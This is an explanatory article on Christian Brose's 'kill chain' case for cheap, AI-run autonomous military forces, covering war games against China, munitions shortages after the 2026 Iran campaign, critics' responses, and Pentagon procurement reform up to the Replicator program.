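# Christian Brose's Kill Chain argument for AI-enabled autonomous military power

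## Who is Christian Brose, and what does he mean by a kill chain?

Christian Brose is an American defense strategist who argues that the United States would lose a war with China unless it rebuilds its armed forces around large numbers of cheap machines run by artificial intelligence. He made the case in a 2019 essay in *Foreign Affairs* and a 2020 book, *The Kill Chain: Defending America in the Future of High-Tech Warfare*. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps from finding a target to acting on it. Brose's central claim is that the side with the faster and more effective kill chain will win. He is president of Anduril, which sells weapons of the kind he recommends.

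### Career

Brose entered government in 2004 as a speechwriter for Secretary of State Colin Powell, and from 2005 to 2008 he was policy adviser and chief speechwriter to Powell's successor, Condoleezza Rice. After a year as senior editor of the magazine Foreign Policy, he went to work in 2009 for Senator John McCain, who later chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. As the committee's staff director, Brose managed its professional staff and led work on the Senate's version of four of the yearly acts that set defense policy and authorize military spending. *Witness Biographies*, on Congress's website, lists him in the post from 2015 to 2018, while CEPA, a Washington think tank, says he held it for four years, which would mean he started in 2014. His best-known claim, that the United States loses almost every war game against China, draws on what he learned in the Senate.

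Brose left the Senate in September 2018, soon after McCain's death, and joined Anduril as head of strategy. He became its president in January 2025. He adapted the 2019 essay from a paper he gave in August 2018, so the core of the argument slightly predates his job at Anduril, although he published all of it while working there.

### The kill chain

Brose divides the kill chain into three steps, which he shortens to "understand, decide, act": understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and taking an action that creates an effect. In a passage that appears in The National Interest's *The Book That Reveals Why America Could Lose World War III* (2020), he notes that, despite the name, the effect is more often non-lethal. Jamming a radar can complete a kill chain, just as bombing it can.

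Brose did not coin the term. Welch, Broyles and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research organization CNA, trace the idea to General John Jumper of the US Air Force, which uses a longer version than Brose's. Heather Penney (2023), in *Winning the Kill Chain Competition*, lists its six steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor finds something, and the same sensor or others fix its position and identify it. The force then keeps it in view, assigns a weapon to it, strikes, and uses a sensor to check whether the strike worked. If the force loses sight of the target, it has to go back to an earlier step.

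The sensors, communications, decision-makers and weapons that carry out kill chains together form a *battle network*. Brose contrasts this with the *platform*, a single large vehicle such as an aircraft carrier, fighter jet or tank, around which the Pentagon usually plans its purchases. He likes to explain the difference with a baseball analogy, in which a team that wants to win games should buy runs, and famous players only insofar as they produce them. He wants the Pentagon to value equipment the same way, by what it adds to the whole chain (CNA, 2021). He also told Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute that he was prepared to believe the best answer could be old systems used in new ways (Clark, 2020).

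The speed of the whole chain matters more than the quality of any one part. In an invented example, a truck-mounted launcher fires a missile, and its crew needs twelve minutes to pack up and drive away. Two forces with identical missiles try to hit the launcher before it leaves.

| Step (invented figures) | Slow chain | Fast chain |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor notices the launch | 1 minute | 1 minute |
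| Analysts or software identify the launcher and fix its position | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| A commander approves the strike and assigns a weapon | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| The missile flies to the target | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total | 18 minutes | 10 minutes |

The slow force strikes six minutes after the launcher has left, while the fast force hits it two minutes before it would have left. The eight-minute difference comes entirely from understanding and deciding, where Brose expects artificial intelligence to help most.

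The enemy can win those minutes back. If it jams the link between the sensor and the commander for three minutes, the fast chain takes thirteen minutes and the launcher escapes. It can also put out a decoy, so that even a chain that works as designed destroys the wrong target. Or the launcher's crew can practice until it leaves in five minutes, which is less than the missile's flight time, so better software would not help. The attacker then needs a weapon already nearby, and only a force with a great many weapons can keep one near every likely target.

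Something similar happened in 1991, when American aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. US planners expected the crews to take half an hour to leave after firing, but some left in six minutes. According to The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea*, a sighting typically took at least thirty minutes to get from a satellite to a strike aircraft, because it passed through a command center in Riyadh and a command plane. Time's *Iraq: The Great Scud Hunt* counted 2,493 missions and no confirmed kills of mobile launchers in Iraq. A war over Taiwan would pose the same problem on a far larger scale. Penney cites a former defense official's estimate that about 80 percent of the targets early in a Chinese invasion would be mobile or quick to relocate.

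Speed also matters little if the chain breaks easily. Suppose a chain has four links, each with an 80 percent chance of surviving an attack. The chain survives only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If a force has three such chains to the same target and they fail independently, at least one survives 79 percent of the time. Welch and colleagues call an arrangement with several pathways a *kill web*. A *kill mesh* has so many pathways that algorithms must choose among them.

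Welch and colleagues found that Chinese military researchers have taken up these American ideas. The Chinese researchers write about closing kill chains faster than the United States can, and about identifying the command posts and communications nodes most worth striking. Most of this published work is still conceptual, but US officials' statements suggest that China has progressed further than its journals show.

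### The argument of the 2019 essay

Foreign Affairs published Brose's *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* in its May/June 2019 issue, and the magazine Majalla later reprinted it. A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology so disruptive that armed forces have to rethink how they fight, what they fight with, and who does the fighting. Brose believes one is under way, and he examines its effects on three things every recruit learns to do: move, shoot and communicate.

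Movement in war is a contest between hiding and finding, and Brose thinks the finders are gaining the advantage. Commercial sensors are getting cheaper and better, and companies now build small satellites to be replaced every few years, like mobile phones. "Stealth technology is living on borrowed time," he writes. Forces that cannot hide must expect heavy losses, so numbers matter again after decades in which the United States chose quality over quantity. Brose proposes to get those numbers through *autonomous systems*, machines that perform delegated tasks without a person directing each step. With no crew aboard, these machines can be smaller and cheaper. He imagines dozens of robotic vessels loaded with missiles in place of one destroyer. Such a force would need less fuel and no food, and it could 3-D print some of its replacements close to where it needs them.

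Brose expects weapons to shoot farther and faster, but he most emphasizes the shrinking time between identifying a target and attacking it. His example is eastern Ukraine after 2014, where Russian forces cut that time to a few minutes, from a drone first spotting Ukrainian troops to a rocket barrage.

Communications have to change too, because a network that runs everything through a central hub fails when the enemy destroys the hub. Brose wants each machine to analyze its own sensor data. The network could then lose some machines and reconnect the rest.

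Brose concludes that a military with small numbers of large, expensive, crewed and hard-to-replace systems will not survive. Elsewhere he calls such weapons *exquisite*. He would instead build large numbers of small systems that are cheap enough to lose in combat and replace, and make them autonomous "to the extent that is ethically acceptable." The Pentagon calls such expendable systems *attritable*. The ethical qualification matters most for an *autonomous weapon*, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Brose thinks existing law and practice can settle many of the moral questions, and he says little in the essay about where the limit on autonomy should be.

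Penney, like Brose, expects China to target American sensors, data links and command posts, but she reaches a different conclusion. She points out that a stealth aircraft such as the F-22 fighter or the B-2 bomber can complete a kill chain by itself, without outside links that an enemy could cut. She wants more aircraft of that class, with cheap drones flying alongside them. Much of the dispute depends on how long stealth will remain effective. If these aircraft stay hard to detect, they are among the most secure kill chains a force can own; otherwise, an enemy can break every step of the chain by shooting down one very expensive airplane. Brose gives no date for the end of stealth, and he allows that autonomous systems may depend on aircraft carriers and other older platforms for some time.

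Some of the essay is speculative. Brose writes that quantum sensors will one day leave nowhere to hide, because they would use the behavior of subatomic particles to detect the air or water that a vehicle displaces, but he says they are "many years off." Orbital weapons and the mining of asteroids for use in space are also speculative. His main case depends instead on cheap satellites, drones, and software that can recognize a vehicle in an image, all of which existed in 2019.

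### The cost condition

In the essay, Brose bases his economic argument on the claim that the United States will win over time if the enemy must spend more time and money destroying American systems than the United States spends replacing them.

Invented figures can illustrate the money half of the condition. Suppose a robotic boat costs $1 million to replace, and the enemy attacks it with missiles that cost $600,000 each and hit half the time. The enemy needs two missiles per boat on average, so each kill costs it $1.2 million and the condition holds. In general, if a missile costs *m* and hits with probability *p*, the average kill costs *m/p*, which must exceed the replacement cost *r*. A $2 billion destroyer falls far short of the condition if destroying it takes forty missiles at $5 million each, since they cost $200 million in total, a tenth of what the ship costs.

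But the boat can also lose its cost advantage if the enemy's defenses get better or cheaper. If the enemy's missiles hit 80 percent of the time, a kill costs $750,000 and the advantage is gone. If the enemy switches to guns or lasers that cost a few thousand dollars a shot, the boat looks as bad a bargain as the destroyer.

The time half can fail even when the dollars compare well. If the enemy sinks 100 boats a month and American factories build 60, the fleet shrinks by 40 a month. Brose has lately stressed this half. Stassis (2026), in *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper*, reported him saying that American forces fired eight to ten years' worth of Tomahawk cruise missile production in the first weeks of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Brose added that the government should keep buying exquisite weapons but stop relying on them alone. This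 position is milder in tone than the 2019 essay and easier to defend.

The condition also depends on the enemy having to shoot at the cheap systems. The enemy can ignore a boat that is too slow or too lightly armed to do harm. And "over time" may mean years, since an opponent with larger factories can tolerate a poor rate of exchange for that long.

### What the book adds

Brose mentions kill chains only briefly in the essay, but in the book he judges everything else by them. According to the chapter outline in American University's *Book Review*, he begins with a 1993 prediction of networked warfare that the United States failed to act on and Russia put into practice in Ukraine in 2014. He then discusses how the Pentagon buys weapons and proposes *human command, machine control*, in which people set the goals and limits and machines carry out the tasks within them. He also expects the ratio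 of people to machines to flip. He told Clark that today's drones are "unmanned" only in name because so many people work behind each one, and he wants a single person to command many machines.

Brose sets out the book's strategic aim in a chapter called "Defense Without Dominance." He does not think the United States can recover its military superiority over China, and he wants it to concentrate instead on "preventing China from achieving a position of military dominance in Asia" (*How China is positioning to neuter America's military status as top dog*, Washington Examiner). China has made it dangerous for American forces to approach its coast, and Brose wants the United States to make it just as dangerous for Chinese forces to move beyond it. In a review also titled *The Kill Chain*, T. X. Hammes (2021) reports that Brose expects parity at best but considers it enough to deter a war.

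Even parity would require more American forces in Asia and, eventually, factories near the front to replace what they lose. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain* (2021), the former US Army officer Mitchell White objects that protecting such sites would take the dominance that Brose says is unnecessary. That is probably too strong, since a defender can keep a base working without controlling everything around it. The factories are still hard to reconcile with Brose's warning in the 2019 essay that future wars will have no rear areas or safe havens, because factories can't scatter as drones can.

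### Does the concept leave too much out?

Hammes, a research fellow at the National Defense University, finds the book worth reading but too narrow. He writes that strategy, resources, operational concepts and training have all decided wars, and that Brose does not consider them. This criticism is partly unfair to Brose's argument as a whole. The cost condition is about resources, and "Defense Without Dominance" is a strategy, though a sketchy one. In the conversation with Clark, Brose also dwelt on new ways of operating, and he named American forces' experience in solving problems in combat as one of the country's biggest advantages. He says much less about how to train people for the force he wants.

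Hammes has a stronger argument if he means that completing kill chains is different from winning a war. Brose's own account of the Iran campaign illustrates this. In the remarks Stassis reported, Brose said that the United States and Israel had done enormous damage to Iran's leadership, military and industry, and that Iran was "still in the fight." He credited Iran's cheap drones, which fits his theory. But two of the world's most capable militaries had completed a great many kill chains without ending the war, and the number of targets they hit does not explain why.

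White's other complaint is about cybersecurity. A force that relies on its network must keep intruders out of it, yet White found that the words "cyber" and "security" never appear together in the book. Brose was less careless than this suggests. In the book he describes cyberattacks slowing the movement of American forces to the Pacific, and in the 2019 essay he predicts that attacks on a system's software will become at least as important as attacks on its hardware. His remedy in the essay is a distributed network, in which machines keep operating when they lose contact with headquarters.

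That remedy works against jamming and the loss of individual machines, but much less well against an intruder who gets into the software. The arithmetic that favored three kill chains over one depends on the chains failing independently, and thousands of cheap drones running the same code do not. One flaw in that code could disable them all at once or feed them all the same false target.

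## Do war games and recent wars show that the United States would lose to China?

Brose opens his book by saying that in war games against China over the previous decade, "we have lost almost every single time." He adds, in a passage that the Washington Examiner quotes, that the Pentagon knows this well and most members of Congress do not. The games he means are classified, so outsiders cannot check the record. In the best-known published games, American forces stop or stall a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but they take enormous losses and use up their best missiles in days or weeks.

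### Where the claim comes from

Brose described the origin of the claim in a public discussion, Brookings' *The Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020). In about 2017, during a fight over the defense budget, he and McCain set up a briefing to show senators what was at stake. The briefing, with defense analyst and former Pentagon official David Ochmanek, covered how American forces compared with China's. A PopMatters review of the book quotes the verdict senators heard, in which "Blue" is the American side: "Blue gets its ass handed to it." Brose was shocked that Pentagon specialists already took this for granted while Congress had no idea.

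Brose saw classified material in that job and may know much more than the briefing contained. His readers get only the summary, so they cannot tell what year each game was set in or what counted as losing.

Brose is clearer about how the defeat would happen. In *Moneyball Military*, a 2023 essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, he explains that the Chinese doctrine of "systems destruction warfare" aims to keep American forces from completing a kill chain at all. China would start with the satellites that American forces use to communicate, navigate and gather intelligence. It could blind them with lasers, jam them or shoot them down. Missiles would hit air bases in the region and destroy aircraft before they could take off. Aircraft carriers would have to stay out of range of China's anti-ship missiles, leaving many targets beyond the reach of their planes. China would also attack the unarmed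 cargo ships and transport aircraft bringing reinforcements across the Pacific.

This would upset the way the United States has planned its wars since the end of the Cold War. Brose told the Brookings audience that planners expected to build up forces at safe bases near the enemy and begin fighting perhaps six months after the enemy's first move. China has spent decades building weapons to deny the United States those bases and that time.

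But one of Brose's own arguments is a reason to think an American defeat is less likely. He borrows from the analyst David Johnson the idea that defense is becoming the stronger form of war, because sensors and accurate missiles make advancing forces easier to find and hit. That favors China against an American force crossing the Pacific. But to invade Taiwan, China would also have to advance, sending transports across about a hundred miles of open water within reach of American and Taiwanese missiles. Brose's strategy of "defense without dominance" depends on this advantage for the defender.

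### What the published games show

In a war game, people play the opposing sides, and umpires or computer models work out the results of their decisions. Designers often use games to look for weaknesses, much as a flight instructor training a pilot simulates engine failures far more often than they happen in real flights. Losing nine games out of ten therefore does not mean a 90 percent chance of losing the war. The ten games may also share an assumption, such as how often Chinese missiles hit moving ships, and an error in that assumption would make all ten results wrong.

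A war game from April 2023 shows how much the result depends on the setup. In *Bad Blood*, Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick (2023) describe the game, which their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), ran for the House committee on China. Members of Congress played the American side, choosing among three military strategies, and two CNAS experts played China. The scenario was an invasion of Taiwan in 2027, and the players had time for only two moves, covering six days of war. Neither side could claim victory. China landed about 50,000 troops but lost more than 40,000 in the landings and the ground fighting, along with over 100 surface ships, 150 aircraft and an aircraft carrier. The United States lost over 90 aircraft and two attack submarines, and one of its carriers was damaged.

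Pettyjohn and colleagues call this a good outcome for the United States compared with other games, which gives Brose some support. The designers also generously assumed that by 2027 the Pentagon would have invested in munitions, spread its forces out and protected its bases better. But they ran the game only once, and they warn that such exercises are not meant as predictions.

The most thorough public series of war games supports Brose's argument less. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published *The First Battle of the Next War* in January 2023, after running 24 games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan stayed autonomous, but they lost dozens of ships, usually including two American aircraft carriers, along with hundreds of aircraft and tens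 of thousands of troops. The designers also changed their assumptions between runs to see which ones mattered. Taiwan lost when the United States stayed out.

Press accounts of classified work are closer to Brose's view. In December 2025 the New York Times editorial board described a secret Pentagon assessment, the "Overmatch brief," which catalogs China's ability to destroy American fighter aircraft, large ships and satellites. The brief is serious evidence of vulnerability, but it does not establish who would win, because the CSIS games show that a force can lose two carriers and still defeat an invasion. Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since Brose was describing games from the 2010s and the think tanks gave the American side the weapons it expected to have in 2026 or 2027.

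The CNAS game raises a different problem for Brose, because bombers and submarines delivered most of the American firepower. Both are among the most exquisite weapons the United States owns, and Pettyjohn and colleagues want more of them. Brose agrees that the country has a decisive advantage under water, but in 2023 he objected that the Navy wanted 66 attack submarines, had 49, and was getting little more than one new one a year. This shortage is a good reason to look for something quicker to build, but it does not show that cheap machines could do a submarine's job. Freymann and Halem (2025), in *The Arsenal of Democracy*, also think the margin of deterrence against China is shrinking fast, and they list submarines, munitions and drones as the most urgent things to buy.

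### How soon the missiles would run out

Brose has shortened his estimate of how long U.S. munitions would last in a war with China. In 2023 he wrote that years of war games suggested the United States would run out of its most decisive weapons in "a few weeks." In December 2024 he told the House committee on China that it would take less than one week, citing games the committee had overseen (Brose, 2024, *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*). By February 2026 he was writing of "days," according to an interviewer at the Hoover Institution (2026).

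The CNAS game, one of the committee's, fits either of the earlier figures, depending on the weapon. The American side used up its long-range anti-ship missiles in three days, while its long-range land-attack missiles would have lasted ten to fourteen. In the CSIS series, too, the newest anti-ship missiles ran out within the first week. Loidolt, a researcher at the National Defense University, interprets the public games as suggesting a figure of weeks. "Less than one week" is therefore accurate for the missiles that matter most against an invasion fleet but too short for the rest of the arsenal.

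Running out of missiles would not mean losing, because China would run low too. Pettyjohn and colleagues expect that American ships and short-range fighters could then move in closer, and that the fighting would become a long war of attrition. Brose is more persuasive about this later stage than about how many days it would take to run out. He told the committee that the country might be ready for day one of a great-power war but was "utterly unprepared for day 30, let alone day 300."

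### What the war with Iran used up

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and bombed it for 39 days before a ceasefire. Brose says American forces fired eight to ten years' worth of Tomahawk production in a few weeks, a claim that is easy to check roughly. Park's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired* cites a Washington Post report of more than 850 fired in the first four weeks. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* cites a later report of more than 1,000 by the ceasefire.

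The number of years depends on the yearly rate used. John (2026), in *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran*, reports that the military bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade. Park writes that the Navy is due to receive 110 in fiscal year 2026, while CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* gives 190 for all the services together. Schneider and Deptula, in *America's Systemic Munitions Shortfall*, put production at roughly 60 a year before a new contract in August 2026.

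| Yearly rate | What it measures | Years' worth in 850 missiles | Years' worth in 1,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Production before the new contract (Schneider and Deptula) | 14 | 17 |
| 86 | Average purchases over a decade (John) | 10 | 12 |
| 110 | Navy deliveries due in fiscal 2026 (Park) | 8 | 9 |
| 190 | All deliveries due in fiscal 2026 (CSIS) | 4.5 | 5 |

Brose's figure fairly measures what the Pentagon had been buying, but it would be misleading as a forecast because output is rising. John reports that CSIS expects the missiles fired at Iran to be replaced by late 2030, and the August contract is supposed to raise production to more than 1,000 a year.

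JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank that focuses on Israel and the Middle East, estimated in July that the United States had about three-quarters of the Tomahawks it needs for deterrence, but only about a quarter of the Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. JINSA calculated these needs roughly, by multiplying what American forces used in 39 days against Iran by 3.5. A war over Taiwan would require a different mix, with many more anti-ship missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* concludes that the depleted arsenal can no longer deter an attack on Taiwan. That is a judgment about Beijing's intentions as much as about stockpiles, and China's leaders would also have to consider submarines, sanctions and the chance of losing an army at sea. In November, as President Trump considered resuming the war against Iran, *Munition Inventories* (Park,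 2026) described a few stocks as critically short.

According to CSIS, the United States still had enough weapons to keep fighting Iran because it could switch to cheaper ones. Once American forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defense, they relied mainly on short-range weapons such as guided bombs. A 1,000-pound guided bomb costs less than $100,000, while a long-range missile carrying the same payload costs $2.6 million. But an aircraft has to fly close to its target to drop a bomb, and China's air defenses are much stronger than Iran's were. American forces might never be able to switch in a war with China, so Brose is right to treat the shortage as more dangerous there.

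Air defense went less well. CSIS found that American forces lacked enough cheap interceptors and sometimes shot down drones with air-to-air missiles costing $1 million each, so Brose's cost condition worked against the United States. Iran's attacks soon dropped off, however. By CSIS's count, Iran fired over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war, but after a week its drone launches were down 83 percent and its missile launches 90 percent. Brose accepted in the Hoover interview that the bombing had degraded a lot of Iran's capacity, but he worried about how quickly Iran could rebuild weapons that are so simple to make. He also said the campaign looked more like the 2003 invasion of Iraq than like a future war between AI-driven forces. By his own account, the campaign tested his warning about stockpiles much better than it tested the force he wants to build.

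### Ukraine, and whether tanks are finished

Brose drew two lessons from Ukraine in 2023. A motivated defender who could find targets and hit them precisely had held off a larger attacker, even with a "cobbled-together" network, and Ukraine had used a decade's production of American antitank and antiaircraft weapons within months. He warned against assuming that China would fight as badly as Russia, whose army he thought corruption had severely weakened.

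Brose has never argued that the war in Ukraine made tanks obsolete. In the Hoover interview he said the lesson was arguably that "the Russians are really bad at using tanks." He proposes a "high-low mix," firing a few expensive weapons together with many cheap ones. Suppose a defender has 20 interceptors, each of which destroys one target. If the attacker fires ten expensive missiles, the defender can stop them all. If the attacker adds 30 cheap ones and the defender cannot tell them apart, half of the 40 get through, including about five of the expensive missiles. This tactic fails if the defender's radar can distinguish the two, because the defender will then shoot down the expensive missiles, which carry bigger warheads, and accept hits from the cheap ones.

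Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that the war in Ukraine shows a revolution in warfare. In a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, he argued that both armies were losing tanks at rates comparable to those of the world wars, when armies kept using tanks despite the losses. In his view, the success of attacks depended largely on how well troops dispersed, took cover and combined their different weapons, and new technology brought gradual change.

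Brose responded to the comparison with World War I in *Moneyball Military*. He wrote that if people who see no major change have to go back to that war for a parallel, the near future will be much more disturbing than anything recent American planning has assumed. This is a good reply to complacency but a weak one to Biddle, who asked whether new technology explains what happened. If Ukraine resembles 1916 because two large armies are dug in with plenty of artillery, the lesson is to buy shells and train troops, with autonomous machines a much lower priority.

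Evidence since then has given Brose's view some support. By April 2026 CSIS was calling first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, vital to the fighting in Ukraine. Brose has also moved a little closer to Biddle's view. At a June 2026 event, he told Stassis and others that no single piece of technology from Ukraine stood out to him, and that he was impressed by the cycle of innovating and rebuilding at scale. An army can learn to do that with almost any weapon, and it depends on people and institutions as much as on machines.

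### The width of the Pacific

Ukraine's drones fly short distances from behind Ukrainian lines. Mitchell White, reviewing the book for The Strategy Bridge, complained that Brose had not connected his enthusiasm for Silicon Valley methods to "the logistical realities of wide oceans." The United States would need bases near China to use a cheap, short-range force, and Brose expects Chinese missiles to destroy those bases.

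Brose answered this objection in his 2024 testimony. He said the small tactical systems familiar from Ukraine would not be enough, and that the United States also needs much larger autonomous vehicles and weapons with the range, payload and survivability for the Pacific. Longer range costs more, however. First-person-view drones reach about 20 miles. The LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, flies roughly 500 miles and costs $35,000, but it carries only a 40-pound warhead. Its cost per pound of warhead is $875, compared with $2,600 for the long-range missile and less than $100 for the guided bomb. The drone therefore costs about one seventy-fifth as much as the missile, but about a third as much per pound of warhead. A 40-pound warhead may be enough for a radar or a parked aircraft, but is less likely to be enough for a warship.

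Geography makes the problem harder. A LUCAS could reach Taiwan from Okinawa, about 400 miles away, but not from Guam, about 1,700 miles away. However, Pettyjohn and colleagues list Okinawa's Kadena Air Base among the most vulnerable places to keep forces. In their war game, most American forces survived Chinese attacks on more than ten bases because the forces had spread out and had advanced defenses, which suggests that nearby bases could still be usable. The Pentagon had not yet made the investments this would require when Pettyjohn and colleagues wrote.

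Brose's answer to White is much stronger under water than in the air, as two of Anduril's own products show. The company took a robotic fighter jet from design to first flight in 556 days. The jet can fly ahead of crewed fighters and take risks that a pilot should not, but like them it needs a runway, and China can bomb runways. Anduril also has a family of large robotic submarines with cheap 3-D-printed hulls. A robotic submarine with enough range could leave from a distant port, so it would not need a base near China.

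## Why does he blame the way the Pentagon buys weapons, and has his remedy worked?

Brose thinks the United States has the money and technology to build the force he wants, but that the Pentagon's buying process can't deliver it. The Pentagon takes so long to choose a weapon that officials must guess what they will need a decade ahead, and almost everyone involved has a reason to keep old programs going. Since 2023 the Pentagon has tried versions of several of his remedies. It now orders cheap drones in much larger numbers, but its first big attempt seems to have fallen far short of its target, and it has only partly built the separate buying system he asked for.

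### From requirement to contract

The Pentagon's process for deciding what to buy, Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE), dates from the 1960s, when Robert McNamara was defense secretary. Brose describes its steps in *Moneyball Military*. Planners first write a "requirement," which describes a capability they expect the military to need. A second group fits it into a five-year spending plan, and a third works out how to buy it. The Pentagon then includes the money in its yearly budget request, and Congress must both authorize the program and appropriate the funds. Brose counts eight groups of legislators involved in those decisions. The Pentagon can sign a contract only after all these steps, often nearly a decade or more after the process began.

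Brose accepts this process for warships and fighter jets, whose next versions will look much like the current ones, but not for drones and software, which change too fast. He told Clark that he would now own "the best flip phone in America" if he had written the requirements for his own phone.

Paul Ignatius, who held senior Pentagon posts under McNamara, thinks Brose misunderstands the five-year plan. In *On Military Innovation, the More Things Change*, Ignatius (2020) explains that the plan was meant to show officials the full cost of a weapon over five years before they committed to it. Brose wants something similar. He complains that the Pentagon leaves out pilots, mechanics and analysts when it compares the cost of crewed and autonomous aircraft. But a process with a sensible purpose can still be too slow for drones, and one of Ignatius's own examples supports Brose's argument. In the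 1960s the Army's weapons experts resisted the AR-15, a rifle with cheap stamped parts designed by an outsider, and an Army inspector general reported that the tests had been rigged against it. The Army later adopted a version as the M-16.

Congress causes another delay, which a better Pentagon process would not fix. Kathleen Hicks, deputy defense secretary from 2021 to 2025, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman write in their 2026 history, *Move Fast and Scale*, that by 2023 the Pentagon had spent a total of nearly five years since 2011 under continuing resolutions. These stopgap laws largely freeze spending at its previous level.

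### Who gains from old programs

Prime contractors, the few large companies that hold most major weapons contracts, have reason to like weapons that are hard to build. In his 2024 testimony, Brose said that the difficulty keeps competitors out and that "cost-plus" contracts let companies charge the extra expense to the government. The military services, which control most of the money and staff for developing weapons, start new designs so rarely that officials load each one with every feature they might want. Members of Congress are reluctant to give up a working weapon, and the jobs that go with it, for a replacement that may arrive years late or never.

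New companies have less to gain. Small ones struggle with the paperwork and slow payments, as Hammes notes in his summary of the book, and large technology firms see little profit in defense. Brose told Clark that officials are so focused on limiting profits that they would rather pay $1 billion for something that earns its maker 2.5 percent than $400 million for something that earns 20 percent. The cheaper deal would earn the company about $80 million instead of $25 million, but save taxpayers $600 million. The figures are extreme, but they show how a rule against excessive profits can raise prices.

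In his review of the book, Jonathan Wong of the RAND Corporation cites the military's attempt to develop a new tactical radio. The military spent $6 billion on it between 1996 and 2011, then canceled the program without producing a radio. Harris, a company that had lost the competition, spent $200 million of its own money on a less ambitious radio, which became standard in the Army and Marine Corps. But Harris knew the military wanted a radio, whereas a company that has to guess what the military wants may have no other customer if it guesses wrong.

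### The missile and the Tesla

Brose has twice compared the JASSM-ER, an air-launched cruise missile, with a Tesla electric car. The missile costs $1.35 million, and its makers can build 525 a year. A Tesla factory builds 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at $37,000 each. Brose doubts that the missile is more complex than the car, let alone that it should cost 36 times as much.

Brose took the missile's price from a budget request, so it includes the contractor's profit, while $37,000 is only what Tesla spends to make a car. The difference in production volume matters more. At 4,500 cars a week, the factory makes about 234,000 a year, roughly 450 times the missile's output. If each doubling of output cut the missile's cost by 15 percent, a plausible rate in manufacturing, building it in Tesla's numbers would take almost nine doublings and bring the cost down to about $320,000, closing more than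 three-quarters of the gap. The missile would still cost nearly nine times as much as the car. Some of that difference would pay for stealth, a warhead and guidance that resists jamming, and some might be the waste Brose complains about, but his comparison doesn't show how much is due to each.

Brose has a better argument about design. He told Congress that commercial methods will never do much for the Tomahawk or the F-35 fighter, because their designers built in features that make mass production impossible. Anduril instead made the airframe of an experimental Air Force weapon with a process used for fiberglass bathtubs, and its fuel tank with one used for large toys.

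The Air Force is about to test this idea on a large scale. It intends to buy nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years, or about 5,600 a year, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). That is more than ten times the JASSM-ER's rate and slightly more than the Tesla factory's weekly output.

### Contests, then a separate market

In the book, Brose proposes setting aside 5 percent of the military budget, almost $40 billion, for innovation. He described to Clark how yearly contests could direct such money. Each year, Pentagon leaders would name a problem, such as protecting an air base from a large missile attack. Companies could enter any technology, old or new. The Pentagon would fund whatever produced the best result and hold the contest again the next year, so that losers had a reason to come back. Brose would leave out aircraft carriers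 and other huge projects. Judging would be the hard part, because no test range can fully reproduce a Chinese attack and an entry might win only because the test was unrealistic.

By 2023 he wanted a separate market for cheap systems. He named the plan after *Moneyball*, Michael Lewis's book about a low-budget baseball team that won by valuing players differently.

| | Existing process | Brose's separate market |
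|---|---|---|
| Main products | Warships, fighter jets, tanks | Drones, small satellites, cheap missiles, software |
| Who chooses | The military services | Mostly the combatant commands, which run operations |
| Starting point | A detailed requirement | A problem to solve |
| Who pays for development | Mostly the government | Mostly the companies |
| Typical contract | Cost-plus | Fixed price, for a few years, with several winners |
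| Time in service | Decades | A few years, then replacement |

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, would do much of the buying and could bypass the services. Brose put the cost in the tens of billions of dollars, close to what the United States had spent helping Ukraine over two years. He wanted Congress to add this money to the defense budget.

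Commanders facing an immediate crisis may buy equipment for it and neglect the problems of the next decade. Brose thinks this matters little for equipment that lasts only a few years, though he concedes that the first purchases would probably be small and make only a marginal difference.

Hammes's main objection, made in 2021, is that no solution can succeed without changing the incentives that lead Congress to support old weapons, and that Brose had no suggestions for doing so. Brose gave a partial answer in 2023, arguing that if the Pentagon buys new machines before it retires old ones, the companies that build the new ones and the states that get the jobs will lobby for more. That could work while the budget is growing, but it postpones the fight over what to cut.

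The plan also fits poorly with Anduril's decision to put most of its production at one site. Brose acknowledged to Congress that spreading factories around the country has political benefits, but he preferred the efficiency of a single site. A plant in Ohio gives Ohio's members of Congress a strong reason to support the program, but most other members have less reason to do so.

In his review for The Strategy Bridge, Mitchell White complains that Brose merely replaces one list of purchases with another and treats a political problem as a bureaucratic one. The first complaint is unfair to the 2023 plan, which would change who does the buying and what companies earn money for. The second is harder to answer, because members of Congress would have to approve a system that gives them less control over spending.

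### Replicator

On August 28, 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Brose welcomed it in *Moneyball Military* but thought it was underfunded. Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years, a small fraction of what he wanted.

Replicator also left most of the existing process in place. Senate appropriators had objected to giving the Pentagon broad freedom to start programs between budgets, so Hicks relied on programs the services already had. DIU coordinated the work, and the services did most of the buying. The main change was to run approvals at the same time, with officials settling a question on one secure call instead of sending a memo from office to office. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement, while the usual steps can take one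 to two years. Deliveries began in May 2024.

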